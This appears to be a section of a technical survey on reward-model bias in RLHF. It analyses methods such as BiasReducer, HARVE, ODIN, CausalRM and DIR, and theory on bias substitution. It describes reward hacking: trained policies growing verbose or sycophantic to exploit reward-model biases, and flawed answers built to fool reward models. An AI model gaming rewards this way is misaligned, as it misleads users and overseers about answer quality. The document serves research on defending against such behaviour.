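BiasReducer first trains a sparse autoencoder to detect these attributes in the embedding. This small network compresses a vector into a list of numbers, keeps only the largest, and reconstructs the vector from them. The training vectors are the differences h⁺ − h⁻ for about 54,000 Skywork preference pairs. An ordinary autoencoder does not fix what each number represents, so Liu and colleagues assign one number to each attribute and add training terms that tie the two together. The number for length, for example, is trained to track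 differences in word count and to rise when a rewrite lengthens a response. Another number captures changes common to all the rewrites, which might otherwise distort the numbers for the attributes. With this supervision, the average correlation between the numbers and their attributes was 0.55, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary autoencoder.

The next step finds out how the score depends on each attribute. Let z be the number for one attribute and C the covariance between z and each entry of the embedding. The covariance between the score and z is then w · C, and the edit is

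w_new = w − λ · [(w · C)/(C · C)] · C

After the edit, the covariance between the score and z becomes

w_new · C = (1 − λ)(w · C)

The component along the bias direction is zero at λ = 1. At λ = 1.5 it has half its original size and the opposite sign, so a reward model that favoured longer responses now penalises them.

If z were 1 for long responses and 0 for short ones, C would point in the same direction as the difference between the group means. BiasReducer estimates C from natural responses, not from matched versions of the same answer. If longer responses in the data are also better, C partly reflects quality, and the edit removes some information about quality along with length.

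To limit this damage, BiasReducer tries values of λ from 0.125 to 2 for each attribute and keeps the one that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on about 13,000 held-out preference pairs by no more than 2 points. But these pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, so an edit that removes a bias the annotators share may look like a loss of accuracy. The 2-point limit would then leave part of the bias in place.

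For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the original scores covary with them, then ranks them again by how much each edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies the edits with the lowest sums, up to four in the full version. This requires the new responses and their scores but no preference labels. On JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of superficial biases, the four chosen edits included the most useful one in 86% of cases, compared with the 57% expected from choosing four of the seven at random. Without labels, however, the method can't tell whether scores covary with length because the reward model depends strongly on length or because the longer answers are better.

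The table gives average accuracy (%) over five reward models. RRM is a method that retrains the reward model on augmented preference data.

| Benchmark | Original | RRM | BiasReducer, one edit | BiasReducer, up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The full version therefore gained 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The gains depended heavily on the direction of the edit. When Liu and colleagues edited the head along the direction that the autoencoder uses to reconstruct an attribute, a single edit gained at most 0.6 points.

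The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is the hardest to interpret because the test always favours the shorter response. Liu and colleagues built it from pairs in which one response was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting, and kept only those where people preferred the other response. A rule that always chose the shorter response would therefore score 100%. Reversing a length bias can only raise the score, and BiasReducer applied a length edit with λ = 1.5 to one reward model on this test. RM-Bench-Hard has a similar slant because its better answers always have the plainer style.

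Training a policy is a fairer test because the policy can write responses of any length. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO for 80 rounds, one using the original 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model and the other using the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of their answers to 100 new prompts from 1 to 10 and marked answers that were verbose or sycophantic.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
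|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

With the edited reward model, both policies wrote shorter answers than with the original one, and quality was higher or unchanged. For Llama, verbosity fell below its starting level while quality rose. Weaker optimisation alone would not normally do that, so the edit probably changed the direction of optimisation. The evidence is still thin because Liu and colleagues do not compare the runs at equal KL, the differences in sycophancy amount to a few answers, and the Mistral reward model had the largest gains on two of the three benchmarks. The judge also checked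 for unsupported confidence, but the table of training results omits it, so a shift toward that bias could have gone unnoticed.

### HARVE

BiasReducer can correct only the attributes that its developers have listed. An earlier method, *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), starts from the reward model's own mistakes. The paper introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one designed to fool a reward model. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, a language model rewrote each good answer to contain one flaw, such as an invented court case or a missing part of a legal test, while keeping the same structure and roughly the same length. The flawed answers were 1% longer on average.

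Eight open reward models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of all pairs, but they did much worse on some kinds of flaw. When the flawed response left out caveats such as "likely" or "generally", one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good response higher only 21% of the time.

For each reward model, HARVE selects the three or four kinds of professional flaw that fool it most. It then constructs the edit in three steps:

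1. For each kind of flaw, take the training pairs in which the reward model prefers the flawed response. Average the difference between the flawed and good embeddings, and scale the result to length 1.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions that span these averages. They form the columns of a matrix U.
3. Replace the reward head with w − αUUᵀw.

At α = 1, this removes every part of the head that lies in the space spanned by the mistakes, which is equivalent to applying Fein and colleagues' projection to several directions at once. HARVE differs in how it finds the directions, and it needs very few examples. Each kind of flaw had about 20 training pairs. On average, the model ranked about nine of them wrongly, and some directions came from only three pairs.

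Liu and colleagues present the choice of these pairs as a way to isolate the features of flawed answers that the reward model scores highly. The average cosine between the head and the estimated direction was −0.05 with all training pairs and +0.24 with only the pairs in which the model scored the flawed answer higher. Some of this increase is automatic, because the model scores the flawed answer higher exactly when w · (h_flawed − h_good) is positive, so the average difference over such pairs must have a positive cosine with w.

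The researchers chose α separately for each model, with values from 1.1 to 2.5. The edited head's weight along any direction v in the space is (1 − α)(w · v), so values of α above 1 reverse the bias. At α = 2.5, the edited model penalises the flaws' direction one and a half times as strongly as the original rewarded it, which could lower the scores of good responses that happen to resemble the flawed ones.

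The eight models' average preference for the good response rose from 62% to 86% on the kinds of flaw that HARVE targeted. Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with ordinary preference data reached about 70%. The paper's text gives the average gain as 21.1 points, but its results for the individual models imply 24.0. On the other kinds of flaw, five models improved and three got slightly worse.

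HARVE also raised average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench by 5.3 points, but one reward model, RM-Mistral, accounts for almost half of the total gain. Liu and colleagues chose α partly based on RM-Bench performance, so the benchmark is not a fully independent test.

The researchers also tested whether the flaw directions represent more than style. They estimated a style direction from the longest and shortest good responses, then split each flaw direction into a part along the style direction and a remainder. Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points, removing only the remainders raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full flaw directions raised it by 16.7 points. The researchers infer that reward hacking comes from features that interact.

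There is a simpler explanation. Write the full direction as v = c · s + u, where s is the style direction, c is a number and u is the remainder. Removing v changes a score gap by

(w · v)(v · Δh) = (c · w · s + w · u)(c · s · Δh + u · Δh)

Multiplying out the brackets gives two cross terms, c(w · s)(u · Δh) and c(w · u)(s · Δh), that neither partial edit contains. The effect of the combined edit can therefore be larger than the effects of the two partial edits added together, even if the features do not interact inside the network.

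HARVE can reverse many wrong rankings using a small set of mistakes. Liu and colleagues did not use the edited models for reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, so their results do not show whether a policy trained on the new rankings would improve.

### Calibrating scores by length

Editing the head requires access to the reward model's weights and embeddings. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, work only with the scores and a measurable feature of each response, usually its length. They assume that the score is the sum of a deserved part and a bias that depends on length alone:

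r(x, y) = deserved reward + bias(length)

If responses of every length are equally good on average, any relation between average score and length must be bias. The calibrated score is therefore

r(x, y) − average score of responses of about the same length

A narrow range of lengths contains too few responses for a reliable average, while a wide one hides how the bias changes with length. The preferred version of the method therefore uses locally weighted regression, which gives the nearest lengths the most influence and reduces the influence of outliers. The estimated bias can then follow any smooth curve, whereas a standard length penalty subtracts the same amount for every extra character.

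In the example with four responses, A and C have length 0 and an average score of 1.6, while B and D are the only responses of their lengths. Subtracting the average score at each length leaves 0.4 for A, 0 for B and D, and −0.4 for C, which matches the differences in true quality up to scale. The assumption holds here because mean quality is 1 at every length. The match also depends on luck, because a response that is the only one of its length always gets a calibrated score of zero, however good or bad it is. On real data, the method therefore needs many responses of similar length.

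Calibration corrects rewards using only length, so it never changes the order of two equally long responses. Editing the reward head can change their order, because the direction it removes may also contain other features. However, calibration can't correct a bias that no simple measurement captures.

On RewardBench, calibration raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points over 33 reward models. The largest gain was 9.2 points and the largest loss about 1. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Calibrating by the number of headings, lists and bold phrases instead of length raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

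Huang and colleagues also used calibrated scores in training. A reward model scored five of the policy's responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. In one setting, a Llama 3 policy with 8 billion parameters reached a length-adjusted win rate of 41.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the original scores and 51.4% with the calibrated ones. Its average response shrank from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. A simple penalty per character reached 50.0%, so most of the gain came simply from discouraging length. Calibration beat the penalty by 1.4 to 4.2 points in all four combinations of policy and reward model.

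The method estimates one curve from responses to many different prompts, so it can create a bias that affects policy optimisation. Suppose a reward model ignores length when it compares answers to the same prompt, but gives higher scores to all answers to essay questions. These answers are also longer. The difference in scores between prompts is harmless because it has no effect on the advantages. But it makes the pooled curve rise with length, so subtracting the curve penalises longer answers to every prompt.

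Fein and colleagues found signs of this problem when they compared calibration with their projection on 64 candidate answers per AlpacaEval prompt. Calibration reduced the average correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, it slightly raised the average size of the correlation, from 0.10 to 0.12, while projection reduced it to 0.04. For the smallest Skywork model, calibration turned a weak preference for longer answers (a correlation of 0.09) into a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.23). Calibration also lowered best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics problems from 62.1% to 61.2%. Lamparth and colleagues later tested both methods under stronger optimisation, where other biases can replace length bias.

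## Training reward models that do not learn the bias

Editing the head of a trained reward model cannot separate two features that the model's embedding has merged, which is largely why Fein and colleagues' edit for sycophancy failed. Retraining can change the embedding. But a model that rewards length often fits the preference comparisons as well as one that rewards quality, so retraining also needs information or an assumption about which features are spurious.

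### A second head for length

One early approach gives the reward model a separate place to put its liking for length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, attached two linear heads to the same embedding:

r_Q = w_Q · h and r_L = w_L · h

The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum r_Q + r_L, so the two heads together have to explain the annotators' choices. A second loss term, calculated over each training batch, assigns length to one of them:

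|correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length

A third term, |w_Q · w_L|, pushes the weight vectors of the two heads to be perpendicular. Normalising the weights stops the quality head from shrinking to zero to meet these conditions. Policy training then uses r_Q and discards r_L.

After training on about 22,000 comparisons, the quality head had a correlation of −0.03 with length and an accuracy of 69.2% on held-out comparisons, against 70.1% for a standard reward model. But it still favoured longer responses. It was right 82.4% of the time when people had preferred the longer response, and only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that the quality head scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs. The standard reward model did so in about 78%. The correlation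 probably doesn't reflect this preference because each batch mixes responses to many prompts. Post-hoc calibration has the same weakness.

The policies provide better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm. They varied the KL penalty and other settings, and used GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with the original model's. At every average length above 210 tokens, the best policy trained on r_Q scored higher than the best policy trained on a standard reward, even though the standard runs also had reward clipping, length penalties and a larger tuning budget. Eight students also preferred the *ODIN* policies' answers when they compared answers of similar average length.

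The KL penalty already varied across the standard runs, so damping the standard reward would only have been equivalent to adding another of those runs. A higher score at the same length is therefore fairly good evidence that the direction of optimisation changed, even though the reward model kept much of its preference for length.

### Splitting the embedding without naming the bias

A developer who uses *ODIN* must know that length is the problem and be able to measure it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which requires no label for the bias. An encoder turns the embedding h into two shorter vectors, z_c with 128 entries and z_n with 512. z_c is meant to hold the causes of human preference, and z_n everything else. The reward head takes only z_c as input.

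Training combines several terms:

- The Bradley–Terry loss makes z_c predict the annotators' choices.
- A penalty limits the information in each vector, like the one in InfoRM.
- A reconstruction loss requires z_c and z_n together to reproduce h.
- An adversarial head tries to predict the annotators' choices from z_n.

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversarial head passes z_n forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient on the way back. The adversarial head therefore learns to predict preferences from z_n, while the encoder learns to prevent this.

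The adversarial term removes information about preferences from z_n, the vector that the reward head does not use, but it does not remove bias from z_c, the vector that the head does use. If annotators favour long answers, length helps to predict their choices, so the adversarial term penalises the encoder for storing length in z_n, while the reconstruction term penalises it for losing length altogether. The encoder can avoid both penalties only by storing length in z_c, where it can affect the reward.

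CausalRM nevertheless did well on a bias of this kind. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset and 20% of the rejected ones. They tested the reward models on pairs in which the phrase appeared at random. CausalRM was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for a standard reward model. A version with a single compressed vector, without the split or the adversarial head, reached 66.8%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from limiting the information in the embedding, with the split and adversarial head adding about four points.

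The researchers also trained policies with PPO on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. GoalRM is a reward model that uses a contrastive loss to shape its embedding.

| Reward model | Problems like those in training | Other problem sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Standard | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| InfoRM | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| GoalRM | 72.5 | 88.5 |
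| CausalRM | 74.0 | 89.6 |

InfoRM's policy often cut its solutions short and omitted the required format for the final answer, so its low figures partly reflect missing formatting. The comparison with the standard reward model is more informative, because whether a final answer is correct does not depend on how any reward model scores it. During training, accuracy rose and fell with the predicted reward under CausalRM, but declined to varying degrees under the other reward models.

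This pattern suggests a better direction, but the table compares policies at the end of training rather than at equal KL, so some of CausalRM's lead may be only because the standard run had passed its peak. In dialogue, where a language model judged the answers, CausalRM's policy won 54.8% of comparisons with the standard reward model's policy and lost 12.1%.

### What a reward model needs to know in advance

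*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, by Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), determines when spurious features can be identified from the data. It assumes that hidden features generate each prompt and response, and proves two results.

The first requires a measured stand-in for the bias, such as response length or a label for flattering phrases. If the spurious features vary enough with this stand-in, unlimited data are enough to recover the largest set of hidden features that are statistically independent of it. The recovered features may be a transformation of the true ones, but they contain the same information.

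Instead of a stand-in, the second result requires several annotators whose rewards depend on different sets of features. Under further conditions, the data determine which features affect every annotator's reward. These shared features are the genuine ones only if every annotator cares about every genuine feature and no spurious feature influences all the annotators.

If thorough answers tend to be longer, thoroughness is not independent of length, so the first approach discards it along with padding. The second approach treats a confident tone as part of quality if every annotator likes it. CausalRM uses neither a stand-in nor separate annotators, so the theorems for these approaches do not guarantee that its split finds the right features.

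Ng and colleagues tested the first approach on small language models, using injected phrases such as "Yes, you are right." They varied how often the phrase accompanied a correct answer in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model was 63% accurate, compared with 47% for a standard reward model. They did not train a policy.

### Removing information about a chosen attribute

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, also start from a named attribute, but they act on the embedding that the reward head reads. Their method, DIR, aims to maximise

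I(predicted preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(predicted preference; b)

The symbol I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Unlike the correlation used in *ODIN*, it captures relationships of any shape. The attribute b describes a pair of responses, for example whether the preferred one is longer, and λ sets how much weight training gives to removing the bias.

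Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so DIR uses a bound for each. For the information to be maximised, it uses a lower bound equal to the negative of the Bradley–Terry loss plus a constant, so the first half of the objective is ordinary reward-model training.

For the information to be minimised, DIR needs an upper bound. A small classifier q learns to predict b from the difference between the two embeddings, Δh = h⁺ − h⁻. The bound is

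average of log q(the pair's own b | Δh) − average of log q(a random pair's b | Δh)

Suppose the preferred response is longer in half of the pairs, and the classifier always gives the true label a probability of 90%. The first average is −0.11 and the second is −1.20, so the bound is 1.10 nats. If the embeddings contain no information about length, the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, so both averages are −0.69 and the bound is zero.

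Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to make classification harder. The reward head computes the scores from the embeddings, so the scores cannot contain more information about b than the embeddings do. But a poor classifier also gives a value near zero, even if the embeddings still reveal length, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the classifier.

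#### Length

Li and colleagues used DIR to train a length-corrected reward model on Skywork preference pairs, in which the preferred responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones. A standard reward model's scores still had a 0.53 correlation with length on RM-Bench, and DIR reduced this only to 0.47.

The policies changed more. After PPO with DIR, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model beat the original model in 54.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Its answers averaged 679 tokens, down from 754 for the original. On AlpacaEval, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 19.7%, versus 13.2% for a policy trained with Skywork's own reward model.

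Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, but a single trivia test accounts for about three quarters of that gain. Weaker optimisation of the same reward would not easily produce both shorter answers and a higher length-adjusted win rate, so the direction of optimisation probably changed. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had compared the runs at equal KL.

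DIR can also be added to DPO as an extra term. This raised the Llama policy's win rate against its starting model from 44.1% to 49.1%, while a version of DPO with a length correction reached 46.6%. All three win rates are below 50%, so none of these policies beat the starting model.

#### Sycophancy and formatting

To study sycophancy, Li and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." into some responses in a preference dataset. In one setting, 40% of the pairs contained the phrase, and it appeared in the preferred response in 70% of those. When the researchers added the phrase to the worse response in each test pair, a standard reward model picked the better response in 82.6% of pairs, InfoRM in 87.2% and DIR in 88.6%. This shows that DIR can resist a stock phrase, but sycophancy that depends on whether the user is right is harder to label and remove.

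In the formatting experiment, a small amount of bad data gave the standard reward model a strong bias. In about 2% of the training pairs, a response was falsely marked as better because it used bold text or a list. After training, the model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%.

Removing the biased examples from the training data reduced the bias equally well, but it lowered accuracy in every RewardBench category by 4 to 8 points. Such a large loss is surprising if the removed examples were only the 2% with false labels. Under DIR, accuracy fell in one category and rose in the other three. The researchers did not train policies on either the sycophancy or the formatting reward models.

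DIR also targeted length and sycophancy together, with a separate classifier for each. Both biases were weaker than in a standard reward model, but each was somewhat stronger than when DIR targeted it alone.

#### Too much correction

A high λ can turn the correction into a new bias. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased DIR's accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, from 47.9% to 64.4%. On the easy pairs, where style favours the correct answer, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.9%. The overall average still rose from 69.4% to 70.2%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the stronger correction. Accuracy on RewardBench also dropped significantly. Li and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments.

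Overcorrection is likely whenever the attribute accompanies real quality, because removing the attribute's influence on the reward also removes some of the influence of quality. Curating the data can have a similar effect, as it seems to have done for the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

### Curved length effects and sparse features

Length can affect the reward even when the two have no linear correlation. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 words receive bonuses of 1, 0 and 1, the correlation is zero, but the reward model favours the shortest and longest responses. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes FiMi-RM, a three-stage method for correcting such nonlinear biases. The first stage trains a standard reward model, which learns the length bias. In the second, a small separate model learns the curve that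 relates length to reward. The third builds this curve into the reward model so that the rest of the score no longer has to represent it.

Zhao and colleagues report higher length-adjusted win rates and less verbose answers with both DPO and best-of-N. Best-of-N's selections changed, so FiMi-RM must have reordered some responses rather than only rescaling their scores. A developer must still identify length as the bias, but does not have to guess the shape of its effect.

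Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, name no bias at all. Their Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) writes the score as a sum over features:

r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_Kφ_K

Here θ_k measures how strongly feature k is present in a response, and φ_k is the feature's weight, which is the same for all responses. The model learns a probability distribution for each of these non-negative quantities, and a penalty keeps the distributions close to ones that favour small values. Features that contribute little to predicting the annotators' choices should therefore end up with almost no weight.

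This helps against weak or accidental associations, but a spurious feature that predicts many choices can keep its weight, as a genuine one can. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 with a standard reward model to 0.12 with BNRM.

The results for policies are mixed. After PPO with BNRM, a Llama 3.1 policy won 49.9% of comparisons with the original model on Arena-Hard and lost 22.4%, with GPT-4.1 as judge. Two human experts who compared 50 pairs of answers preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the original 31%. On eight standard tests, average accuracy rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, almost entirely because of two question-answering tests. For a second policy, it barely changed, from 62.1% to 62.3%. (The paper reports much larger gains, but its averages for the original models include a ninth, harder test.)

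The Arena-Hard and human evaluations compare the trained model with the original, so they show that training helped but not that BNRM guided it better than a standard reward model would have. Best-of-N again tests this more directly. As N increased, the standard reward model began to select responses with lower gold scores, while BNRM's selections continued to follow the gold reward, so the two reward models must have ranked the responses differently.

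### Changing the comparisons

Extra training pairs can also settle what the original comparisons leave open. In the earlier example with two features,

r = a · quality + b · length

every better response was longer by the same amount, so the loss depended only on a + b. Now add pairs of equally good responses that differ in length, and label the longer one as better half the time. The loss on these new pairs is lowest when b = 0. The original pairs still determine a + b, so the only solution that fits both sets puts all the weight on quality.

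Several methods build such pairs. Yang and colleagues describe RRM as augmentation that removes artefacts unrelated to the prompt. For example, a polished answer to a different question looks like a good response but is useless for the current prompt, so a pair that marks it as worse teaches the reward model not to reward polish alone. Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues (2025), augments the data to separate quality from style. Bharadwaj and colleagues use counterfactual pairs, in which a rewrite changes one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and keeps the rest as similar as possible.

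The labels on these pairs matter as much as the texts. If the longer of two equally good responses is always labelled worse, the loss on the new pairs keeps falling as b becomes more negative. Training can compensate on the original pairs by raising a, so neither set stops the reward model from learning to penalise length. Rewrites also have to preserve quality, because a language model that shortens an answer may remove a useful caveat, and the reward model then learns that caveats do not matter.

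The BiasReducer experiments tested RRM only as a ranker, so they do not tell us where a policy trained on its scores would go.

### Giving less weight to biased choices

Developers can also keep the original pairs and reduce the influence of doubtful ones. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate the probability D that an annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. One example is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The loss for each pair becomes

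−log σ(m · [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]), where m = σ(k · (t − D))

The weight m falls from near 1 to near 0 as D rises past the threshold t, and k sets how sharply it falls. The estimate is about the annotator's choice, not the question, so an annotator who avoids the fallacy keeps a high weight.

The effect is easiest to see when three of four annotators choose the biased answer. Let d be the biased answer's score minus the correct one's, m_b the weight on the three biased labels and m_g the weight on the correct label. At d = 0, the loss has a slope of

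(m_g − 3m_b)/2

If the slope is positive, the loss is lowest at a negative d, so the correct answer receives the higher score. This happens exactly when m_g is more than three times m_b. Giving all pairs the same weight, large or small, only rescales the fitted scores, and the biased answer still scores higher.

Horter and colleagues tested this on a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 cognitive biases. They simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy with GRPO. Before training, the policy chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. With equal weights, this fell to about 2%, and with weights that depended on the estimated bias, it rose to 67.6%. When biased choices outnumbered correct ones by five to one, the policy's accuracy after training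 was 1.8% with equal weights and 53.5% with bias-dependent weights. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not change significantly.

This is the clearest reversal among the retraining experiments, because the two rewards led the same policy toward opposite answers and the correct answers were known. It is also artificial, because the annotators were simulated and there were only two answers to compare. The researchers chose k and t using questions with known answers, and calibrated the judge using 20 labelled examples of each bias.

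The effect of the weighting depended largely on how well the judge could recognise a bias. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the policy's accuracy was over 80 points higher than with equal weights. For the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the difference was at most one point. A judge that shares the annotators' preference for long or agreeable answers would give full weight to choices that reflect that preference.

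## When removing one bias pushes the policy toward another

Most tests of a correction check whether the targeted bias is gone. But spurious features tend to occur together, so correcting for one can move the policy along another. In the example with four responses, removing the length bonus raised mean confidence as well as mean quality. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues use the term bias substitution for cases where removing one bias shifts the policy along another spurious feature and true reward does not improve.

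### Linear reliance on a feature

Let φ₁, …, φ_K be features that a developer can measure in a response, such as its length or how confident it sounds, and let Φ be the vector of all K values. The linear reliance of the proxy reward r on these features is the list of coefficients g for which g₁φ₁ + … + g_Kφ_K comes closest to r by least squares:

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φ r]

The averages are over the audit distribution, the fixed set of responses on which the developer tests the reward model. Because least squares fits all the coefficients together, the length coefficient measures how the score changes with length when the other listed features stay the same.

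The standard correction subtracts one feature's contribution:

r_new = r − g_i · φ_i

On the audit distribution, the reward r equals the weighted sum of features plus a remainder that is orthogonal to every feature. Subtracting the term for feature i leaves the other terms and the remainder unchanged, so refitting gives a coefficient of exactly zero for feature i and the old values for the rest. A developer who checks the correction on the responses used to estimate g_i will therefore always see it succeed.

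The same guarantee does not hold for the responses that the optimised policy writes (the policy-induced distribution). Suppose length is the only listed feature, and a reward model gives one point per unit of length up to two units and none beyond that. If the audit responses have lengths 1 and 2, the linear reliance is 1, and the subtraction removes the bias completely. If the policy then writes responses of lengths 3 and 4, the corrected reward gives them −1 and −2 points for length. The formula gives a reliance of −0.44 on these responses, so the corrected reward penalises length. Real reward models may have similar curves. Lamparth and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues' finding that the relation between length and score flattens beyond about 100 tokens.

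Features can shift even when the proxy is exactly linear and its reliance is the same on every distribution. Suppose that under the reference policy the features follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and that the proxy gives a points per unit of length. Removing this bonus changes the optimal policy's mean value of feature j by

−a · Σ_j,length / β

If confident responses tend to be short, confidence covaries negatively with length, and removing the length bonus makes the policy more confident. The reward for confidence stays the same, but the policy is no longer rewarded for longer responses, which tend to be less confident.

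### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues compare the optimal policies for the original and corrected rewards at the same β. They classify the correction by how the mean true reward changes and whether the mean of any other spurious feature shifts. A feature is spurious if the average true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed.

| Mean true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
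|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The four-response example is only a partial success because confidence rose along with quality. A developer who measured only quality would see the improvement but miss the rise in confidence.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature carried useful information. To distinguish these causes, Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting only a fraction of the estimated reliance and trying several fractions. If any fraction gives higher true reward than the original proxy, the full correction was too strong, and if none does, weakening the correction will not help.

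The outcome can also depend on the choice of audit set. In one simulation, the proxy's length term was length + length², with length measured from the reference policy's average. An audit set centred on that average gave a reliance of 1, and the correction lowered true reward by 0.10, a case of harmful substitution. An audit set of responses 1.5 units shorter gave a reliance of −1.40, so the correction added a bonus for length. True reward then rose by 0.14, a contaminated success. The reward model, the reference policy and β were the same in both cases.

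### What a fixed test set cannot reveal

The paper's first theorem states that, for any β, there are four reference policies for which the audit responses, their features, the true reward, the proxy and the correction are identical, but the outcomes are success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. Any score computed on the audit distribution, such as ranking accuracy, win rate or the linear reliance itself, is therefore the same in all four cases, even if the developer knows the true reward of every audit response.

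The proof builds the four cases from three features, which we call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, and the proxy is the sum of all three. In the audit set, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, so the reliance on length is 1 and the corrected reward is confidence plus quality. The reference policies differ only in how length varies with confidence and with quality. The formula for mean shifts then gives the outcomes, where δ is a small positive number.

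| Outcome | Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | +1/(2β) |
| Contaminated success | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/(2β) | +1/(2β) |
| Harmful substitution | 1/2 | δ | −1/(2β) | −δ/β |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/(2β) |

Confidence falls in the case labelled harmful substitution. The case qualifies because the definition counts a shift in either direction, but the policy has not replaced length with confidence in the ordinary sense. The theorem would still hold if the definition counted only increases, because changing the covariance of length and confidence from 1/2 to −1/2 makes confidence rise by the same amount and leaves the changes in quality unchanged.

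The outcome depends on the reference policy, and a fixed test set contains no information about which one a developer will use. Adding more categories of test questions does not change this. The same limitation applies to RewardBench and RM-Bench, even though RM-Bench varies the style of its responses.

Audit scores are still useful despite the theorem, because a better score makes a better policy more likely, even though it cannot guarantee one. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with the quality of the result of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO.

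A developer can get around the theorem if the audit responses come from the reference policy and β is known. Weighting each response by exp(r/β), once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, gives estimates of both optimal policies without training either. These estimates become unreliable when the optimised policy often produces responses that the reference policy rarely produces, which is when reward hacking is most likely.

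### Adding the policies' own responses

Under the second theorem, a developer can identify the outcome by measuring the average true reward and the average of every listed spurious feature on responses from both optimised policies. This is enough because the table defines the outcomes only by changes in these averages. The theorem holds however the developer produced the two policies, so it also covers DPO, which has no separate reward model to audit.

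In practice, the developer has to use some measure of quality in place of the true reward and decide which features to list. If the policy shifts along an unlisted feature, harmful substitution looks like overcorrection and contaminated success looks like success. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who tracks several features can certify only that no substitution occurred among those features. They add that a partly useful feature, such as length, may not count as spurious, so the classification is more likely to miss substitution than to report it falsely.

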